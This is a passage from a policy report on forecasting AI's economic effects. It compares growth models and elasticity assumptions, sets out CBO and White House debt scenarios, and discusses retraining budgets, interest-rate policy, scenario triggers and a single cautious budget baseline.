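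*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar spread in experts' forecasts. About half of the variation came from disagreement between experts, and half from each expert's own uncertainty. The vast majority of the forecasts still fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings that superintelligence is imminent.

Leaders of AI companies have reasons to predict fast progress, since high expectations help them raise money and recruit staff. They also know about unreleased models and control how much they spend on new ones. This gives them an advantage in forecasting what AI will be able to do, but not in forecasting how hospitals or builders will use it, so planners need other sources for estimates of growth.

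### From test scores to output

There is no accepted method for converting AI's test scores into the share of the economy's work it can do. A model that doubles its score on a coding test may be able to do twice as much paid work, or hardly any more. Lee warns that the relationship between test scores and performance at work can change quickly as companies find new ways to use AI. Korinek and Suh measure a task's difficulty by the computation it requires, and GATE calculates the automated share of work from effective compute. GATE also treats all progress in algorithms as the same, although an algorithm that lets AI do an old task with less computation does not necessarily let it do a new one.

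GATE shares some weaknesses with the exposure method. Its list of tasks is fixed, and it does not separate manual from mental work. It assumes that AI can replace people in physical tasks without robots. It also leaves out the supply of training data. The *GATE* paper acknowledges that there is little evidence for many of the model's main values.

The elasticity of substitution is the most influential of those values. The table shows the results of applying Jones and Tonetti's formula to the three models' elasticities.

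| Share of tasks made free | Elasticity 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti) | Elasticity 0.5 (Korinek and Suh) | Elasticity about 0.6 (GATE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 times today's output | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 50% | 1.3 times | 2 times | 2.9 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 35 times |

The choice of elasticity hardly matters when 10 percent of tasks are automated, but at 90 percent, output is thirteen times as large under GATE's elasticity as under Jones and Tonetti's. Economists estimate elasticities from past changes in prices and wages, when machines were taking over a small share of tasks at a time. Those estimates may not hold when machines do almost everything. People might find substitutes for expensive human services, or the remaining tasks might be the ones that have no substitute.

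*Forecasts of AI Growth Extended* (2025), a table of published estimates of AI's effect on growth, lists 0.29 percentage points from economists at the European Central Bank and 30 points from Epoch AI. Exposure forecasts vary less, from Acemoglu's 0.06 points a year to about 1.3, partly because they all leave out the possibility of explosive growth.

### Physical and legal limits

Factories, mines and power stations limit how fast an economy can grow, however capable its software. Korinek and Suh test this by adding a fixed resource, such as land or minerals, that earns a tenth of all income. Even in the business-as-usual scenario, wages then peak after about ten years, and growth eventually stops. Over a ten-year forecast, construction time probably matters more than the total supply of minerals. GATE makes rapid construction more expensive but doesn't model electricity supply or chip factory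 capacity separately.

Laws can also reserve work for people. A country may let AI draft a judgment but require a judge to decide the case. GATE leaves out such rules. Korinek and Suh show that if society reserves enough jobs for people, such as judges and priests, wages can keep rising even once machines can do every job. Which jobs to reserve is a political choice, and forecasters can't predict it from how AI's capabilities will grow.

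### 150 years of steady growth

History is the strongest evidence against forecasts of explosive growth. Jones notes in *AI and Our Economic Future* that American growth has stayed near 2 percent a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, cars and computers. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes his example that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s. Someone who knew in 1970 that this would happen might have predicted an economic revolution, but growth stayed at about 2 percent.

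Jones and Tonetti estimate that if firms had stopped automating more tasks in 1950, American business would have lost at least 87 percent of its later TFP growth. Steady growth already depended on continual new automation, so AI may partly replace earlier sources of growth as they run out. A forecaster who adds AI's whole contribution to a trend that includes past automation would count some growth twice.

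The historical record is weaker evidence about AI that could do nearly every task, because no earlier technology could do its own research or take over the last bottlenecks. Jones thinks growth could well accelerate, but argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that the large gains will wait until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. In the cautious version of Jones and Tonetti's model, growth follows almost the same path for the next 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or never manage the last 3 percent. After that, growth explodes if machines can do every task and falls back if they can't, so decades of ordinary growth would not show which outcome was coming.

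## What planners can do when the forecast may be wrong

Governments have to set budgets and interest rates and fund training courses years before anyone will know which of these forecasts was right. A mistake about AI has different consequences for each planner, so a forecast that is prudent for one can be risky for another.

| Planner | Decision | Horizon | If AI does less than forecast | If AI does more than forecast |
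|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget office | How much the government can spend and borrow | Ten years, or thirty for debt | Tax revenue falls short and debt rises | The government cuts services it could have afforded |
| Labour or education ministry | Which courses to fund, and for whom | Months for a short course, decades for a career | People avoid jobs that would have lasted | People lose their jobs before any help is ready |
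| Central bank | Interest rates | One to three years | Rates are too low and prices rise faster | Rates are too high and people lose work needlessly |

### Four scenarios for the federal debt

CBO projects that US federal debt will rise from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent in 2056, assuming AI has only a small effect. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) add four scenarios to CBO's projections to estimate how debt would change if AI had a larger effect. They don't assign probabilities to the scenarios because they consider that too difficult.

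| Scenario | Extra TFP growth a year | Fall in number of workers | Who gets the extra income | Debt in 2056, compared with CBO's projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | 39 points of GDP lower |
| Inequality rises | 0.5 points | None | The richest fifth | 49 points lower |
| Jobs disappear and new ones emerge | 0.5 points | 2% | The richest fifth | 49 points lower |
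| Capital wins | 1 point | 6% | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | 49 points lower |

The extra TFP growth applies to businesses outside farming, which make up about three quarters of the economy. After thirty years, GDP is 16 percent higher in the first three scenarios and 35 percent higher in the last.

The budget improves more when only the rich gain, because the richest fifth pay 25.9 percent of their income in federal taxes, compared with 20.6 percent for all households. The last scenario has twice as much extra growth but does not reduce debt any further, because Dynan and colleagues assume a tax rate of only about 15 percent on the new capital income. If workers in the richest fifth shared that income, debt would be 94 points lower, below today's level. A budget office therefore has to forecast who receives the gains as well as how large they are, but a task-exposure calculation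 of TFP gives only their size.

Debt is also a poor guide to how people fare. It is the same in the second and third scenarios, although in the third about 3 million people at any time are unemployed or have left the labour force because of AI. The debt estimate leaves out the extra benefits the government would pay them.

Much of the improvement may never happen. In the first scenario, 30 of the 39 points come from federal spending growing more slowly than the economy. Only 2 points come from higher revenue relative to GDP, and 7 from the combined effect of higher GDP and higher interest rates on existing debt. Spending grows more slowly partly because Social Security pensions rise with prices, not wages, after people retire. CBO also assumes that the spending Congress approves each year rises only with inflation for the first decade. In the first scenario, that spending falls from 6.1 to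 4.5 percent of GDP between 2025 and 2056.

Congress has not behaved that way in the past. Dynan and colleagues point out that revenue, defence spending and most other spending outside the largest benefit programmes have shown no trend relative to GDP for decades. If that continues, much of the 30 points disappears. Elmendorf told The Center Square, a news service, that AI improves the budget only if the government does nothing about the disruption, which he neither expects nor recommends. Even if the government did nothing, debt would reach 136 percent of GDP in the first scenario.

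Estimates can also depend heavily on what a model includes. *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget?* (Gaudette and Moller, 2026) describes work by Yale's Budget Lab in which AI cuts the 2035 deficit by 1.6 percentage points of GDP. The cut shrinks to 0.8 points when the model includes people who leave the labour force and spending on those who lose their jobs.

The Washington Examiner opinion article *Can AI avert the impending federal budget crisis?* (2026) projects that faster productivity growth would raise the 2035 deficit from 7.2 to 7.9 percent of GDP, because higher interest rates and health costs would outweigh the added tax revenue. Its model assumes that health care gets none of the extra productivity, which is pessimistic over ten years. CBO's alternative scenarios make a more optimistic assumption, holding Medicare spending fixed for the first decade.

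### The White House's 3 percent

The White House (2026) expects real GDP growth to average 3.0 percent a year from 2026 to 2036, compared with about 1.8 percent in CBO's forecast. According to Econbrowser's *What Drives the Administration’s Trend GDP Forecast?* (2026), the administration expects output per hour outside farming to grow by 2.9 percent a year. It expects almost no growth in the labour force, according to American Action Forum's *Productivity and Politics*. Output per hour grew by about 1.3 percent a year from 2013 to 2019, so AI and the administration's other policies would have to add 1.6 points. That is slightly more than Goldman Sachs expected from AI in its 2023 forecast, one of the most optimistic based on task exposure.

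The debt appears to be under control in one forecast but not the other. American Action Forum's *CBO’s Estimate of the President’s FY 2027 Budget* calculates that the president's budget would leave debt at 94 percent of GDP in 2036 under the White House's assumptions and 121 percent under CBO's. Most of the gap comes from their different growth forecasts.

The White House also expects the interest rate on ten-year government bonds to fall from 4.3 to 3.3 percent, which is hard to reconcile with its growth forecast. Dynan and colleagues report that CBO expects faster productivity growth to raise interest rates by roughly the same amount, since firms borrow more when investment pays better.

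The White House estimates that one extra percentage point of growth every year to 2036 would reduce deficits by about $4.3 trillion, and one extra point on interest rates would increase them by about $3.8 trillion. If both happened, the higher rates would cancel nearly nine tenths of the gain from growth. The offset is smaller over thirty years, because extra output keeps accumulating. Dynan and colleagues suggest it could also be smaller if foreign investors supplied much of the money.

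Past forecasting errors are a reason to be sceptical of the higher figure. Since 2002, administrations have overestimated growth over the following two years by an average of 1.0 point, while CBO has overestimated it by 0.4. The White House blames its larger error partly on assuming that Congress will pass the president's proposals, and the current forecast makes the same assumption. The forecast is also old. The administration finalised it in November 2025, and Econbrowser's *The Blackest Black Box Mid-Session Review Ever* found no new growth forecast in the budget update that followed.

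### Training money and unstable rankings

Suppose a ministry has $1 billion to retrain people in highly exposed occupations, out of a workforce of 10 million spread evenly across occupations. One of the AI raters that Yin and colleagues tested rated 3 percent of occupations as highly exposed. By that rating, 300,000 people would qualify and the ministry could spend about $3,300 on each, which might pay for a short course. Another rater put the share at 51 percent, so 5.1 million people would qualify and the ministry could spend less than $200 on each, which would pay for very little.

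If the ministry funded the most exposed quarter of occupations, the total would no longer depend on the rater, but the choice of occupations still would. Rankings based on usage records are no steadier. In Anthropic's data, many occupations moved to a different quarter of the ranking within fourteen months, which is shorter than many courses. Yin and Ogut's correction for who uses AI also changes the ranking so much that the ministry might retrain cashiers instead of statistical assistants.

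Other scoring methods give more consistent results. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) rates how well AI could learn tasks through reinforcement learning, which trains AI by rewarding good results. Three AI raters gave very similar scores, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 for individual tasks. All three ranked computing highest, office work next and construction lowest. A ministry could rely on this broad ranking, but would have expected most of it without the scores.

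An exposure score does not show who needs training, even if it is stable. Mouchel and colleagues point out that the 2023 scores rate general paediatricians as 48 percent exposed, but that is no reason for a ministry to start retraining them. An office clerk with a similar score may be in real difficulty. Manning and Aguirre (2026), cited by Dynan and colleagues, found that millions of highly exposed Americans would struggle to change jobs, many of them clerical and administrative workers.

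Such people lose a lot of income if they get no help. Studies of job loss find that earnings often stay lower for years. Americans who were telephone operators when mechanical switching reached their cities tended to be in lower-paid occupations ten years later, or to have stopped working.

The evidence suggests that a ministry should choose training courses based more on local hiring than on exposure. Katz and colleagues (2022), cited by Dynan and colleagues, found that US government training programmes had a mixed record overall, but that those that screen applicants, teach skills for industries with strong local demand and give personal support led to large, lasting increases in pay. Short courses also let people retrain if their next job changes too.

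Elmendorf would offer help to anyone who loses a job, whatever the reason. He would revive and widen Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme that served people who lost jobs to foreign trade until it lapsed in 2022. It offered training, job-search help and, for people over 50, up to two years of payments covering half of any drop in pay. Officials would not need an exposure ranking, and they would not have to prove that AI caused a layoff, which he thinks they could seldom do.

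The plan would miss young people who never got a first job, because they have not lost one. The evidence of harm is clearest for young people, whose hiring in exposed occupations has fallen. As a possible remedy, Dynan and colleagues mention that the government could encourage or subsidise employers to coordinate their hiring of junior staff. Employers train too few beginners because trained staff can leave for a competitor, and they could train even fewer if AI does the simple work that used to make beginners worth hiring.

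### Interest rates

A central bank raises interest rates when spending grows faster than the economy's capacity to produce. Suppose it believes that capacity is growing by 3 percent a year, but the true figure is 2 percent. If it lets spending grow at 3 percent, spending will be about 2 percent too high after two years, and firms will raise their prices. If it makes the opposite mistake, about 2 percent of capacity will stand idle after two years, and some people will be out of work unnecessarily.

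Kevin Warsh, the chairman of the US Federal Reserve, has argued that AI could make the economy more efficient and so allow lower interest rates. *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026) describes a more cautious speech he gave in November. He said AI could keep growth well above its long-run average by speeding up innovation, but he also warned of widespread job losses, and of a fall in share prices and a slowdown if AI investments disappoint. He did not mention inflation, although many of his colleagues blame data centre construction for faster price rises and have signalled support for higher rates.

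Both sides of this disagreement could be right about AI, but at different times. Companies are spending on data centres now, which raises demand for electricity, chips and construction workers, while productivity gains build up as firms adopt AI. In the opinion column *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed*, Levin (2026) calls the idea that AI will lower inflation a long-run bet. Ten-year forecasts are therefore of little use for setting interest rates over the next two years. Even in the long run, faster growth tends to push rates up, as CBO expects, so optimism about AI is a weak argument for permanently low rates.

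Warsh has set up a task force on AI and productivity, and the Fed's staff have begun to study scenarios. According to EconoTimes' *Warsh Says AI Could Lift U.S. Growth but Warns of Economic Risks* (2026), the scenarios range from higher productivity near full employment to higher unemployment. Studying scenarios suits a central bank better than other planners because the bank meets every few weeks and can reverse a mistake quickly, which a student halfway through a degree can't do.

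### Ranges, dated scores and scenarios

The simplest remedy is to publish a range. Aghion and Bunel's lowest and highest inputs gave 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points of extra growth a year. CBO's rule of thumb is that 0.1 points is worth about $300 billion over ten years, so the range runs from about $0.2 trillion to $3.7 trillion. A finance minister cannot build a budget around a range that wide, and will probably use the middle of it as the forecast. A range also covers only the inputs that the forecaster varied. If every version assumes a fixed list of tasks, the true figure can fall outside the range.

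Mouchel and colleagues want any exposure index that guides policy to be published with its methodological choices and the results under the alternatives. That would help a ministry more than a single margin of error. The ministry can act on a finding that payroll clerks are among the most exposed workers if it holds whatever weight the index gives software tasks. If the clerks drop out of that group at another weight, officials know that the finding depends on the method.

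Lund and colleagues recommend that researchers update their scores as AI improves and label each version. But a new version often uses a new rater, so a rise in the score for clerks could mean that AI has improved or that the new rater scores higher. Researchers can separate the two by having the old and new raters score the same tasks in the same year, and by comparing scores over time only when they come from the same rater. The open index that Mouchel and colleagues built makes such checks possible. A ministry should still not change its programmes with each update, because colleges cannot redesign courses every few months.

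Scenarios let a planner examine outcomes that an exposure calculation leaves out, including the much larger changes in capability-based models. For example, Dynan and colleagues compared scenarios and found that how governments tax capital matters as much as a doubling of AI's effect on productivity. They acknowledge that they have no scenario in which AI has little effect, or in which it helps lower-paid workers most.

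The main objection to using scenarios is that politicians can choose the one they like. A government that wants to cut taxes can cite the fast-growth scenario and ignore its job losses. Publishing each scenario's probability would make this harder, but Dynan and colleagues may be right that nobody can estimate those probabilities well. A budget office can at least require anyone who uses a scenario's growth rate to also use its unemployment rate and costs.

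### Triggers and insurance

Legislators could also agree in advance on what to do if a scenario starts to come true. Dynan and colleagues suggest that a programme like Trade Adjustment Assistance could start automatically if unemployment stays above a set level. The government could also start buying company shares for the public if capital's share of income rises above a threshold. This would let the government respond faster. When Chinese imports displaced American factory workers in the 2000s, much of the policy debate came after the damage had set in.

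A trigger works only if its indicator moves in time. SCSP's *AI and the Future of Work*, the preliminary report of a task force led by two US senators, the chipmaker Nvidia and a policy group, warns that employment and productivity figures lag behind changes in hiring and skills. The national unemployment rate may also hide a rise among a small group of workers. Ahn and Carollo's most exposed group makes up 4 percent of the labour force, so the rise of 1.4 points in its unemployment rate adds less than 0.06 points to the national rate, which is too little to set off any sensible trigger.

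A narrower indicator, such as hiring of people under 25 in exposed occupations, would react sooner. But using it means relying on the exposure ranking again, and it can fall for reasons unrelated to AI, such as high interest rates. Productivity figures are no more reliable, since Britain's statistics agency more than doubled its estimate of recent productivity growth in a single revision.

A false alarm does little harm if the policy it triggers is useful anyway. Training and income support, for example, also help people who lose their jobs because of high interest rates. A false alarm that triggered new taxes on AI companies would do more harm, because it would penalize them for a downturn they may not have caused.

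The same reasoning supports policies that help in every scenario. Lund and colleagues cite Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), who call these "no regret" policies and count early-warning systems and stronger protection for workers among them. Dynan and colleagues favour starting small, for example with a modern version of Trade Adjustment Assistance that the government can expand later. They did not calculate what this approach would cost if AI turned out to be harmless.

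The cost of training and job support can be roughly estimated from Trade Adjustment Assistance, which served 107,454 people in 2021 with $633.6 million, or about $5,900 each. Helping the 3 million people in the third scenario at that price would cost about $18 billion a year, or about a quarter of one percent of federal spending. Expanding the programme to 28 times its 2021 size seems harder than finding the money, and this is the best argument for starting before the need is clear.

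Some proposals fail this test. Buying shares with borrowed money exposes the government to losses if the AI boom ends badly, when tax revenue would also fall. Paying everyone $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion, so it makes sense only if something like the last scenario happens.

### One cautious baseline

Budget offices have good reasons to keep a single central forecast. CBO uses its own economic assumptions to estimate the cost of the president's proposals, so that Congress can compare them with current law on the same terms. Otherwise, a government could make a budget look affordable by raising its growth forecast, and the administration's record since 2002 suggests that this is a real danger.

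A single baseline also keeps short-lived alarm or optimism from driving budgets. The OBR spent years lowering forecasts that had assumed a return to faster growth. In 2013, Frey and Osborne estimated that 47 percent of US jobs were at high risk of automation. A government that read this as a prediction of job losses would have prepared for mass unemployment while the number of jobs grew.

A low growth forecast is a cautious basis for planning debt, but it also implies that AI will disrupt few jobs. A ministry therefore takes a risk if it uses that forecast to plan unemployment insurance or training. Elmendorf says he would now include a bigger boost from AI than CBO does, although he doubts that anyone can know the right figure.

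A baseline also doesn't show how a law would perform if the forecast were wrong. Extending unemployment benefits looks cheap when forecast unemployment is low. In the "capital wins" scenario, it would cost far more but also help far more people. CBO could keep using its baseline for the official cost of each bill, and also publish the cost of the largest programmes under two or three other scenarios. Congress would still have one number for its budget rules, and would know in advance which programmes would become expensive if AI displaced many workers.
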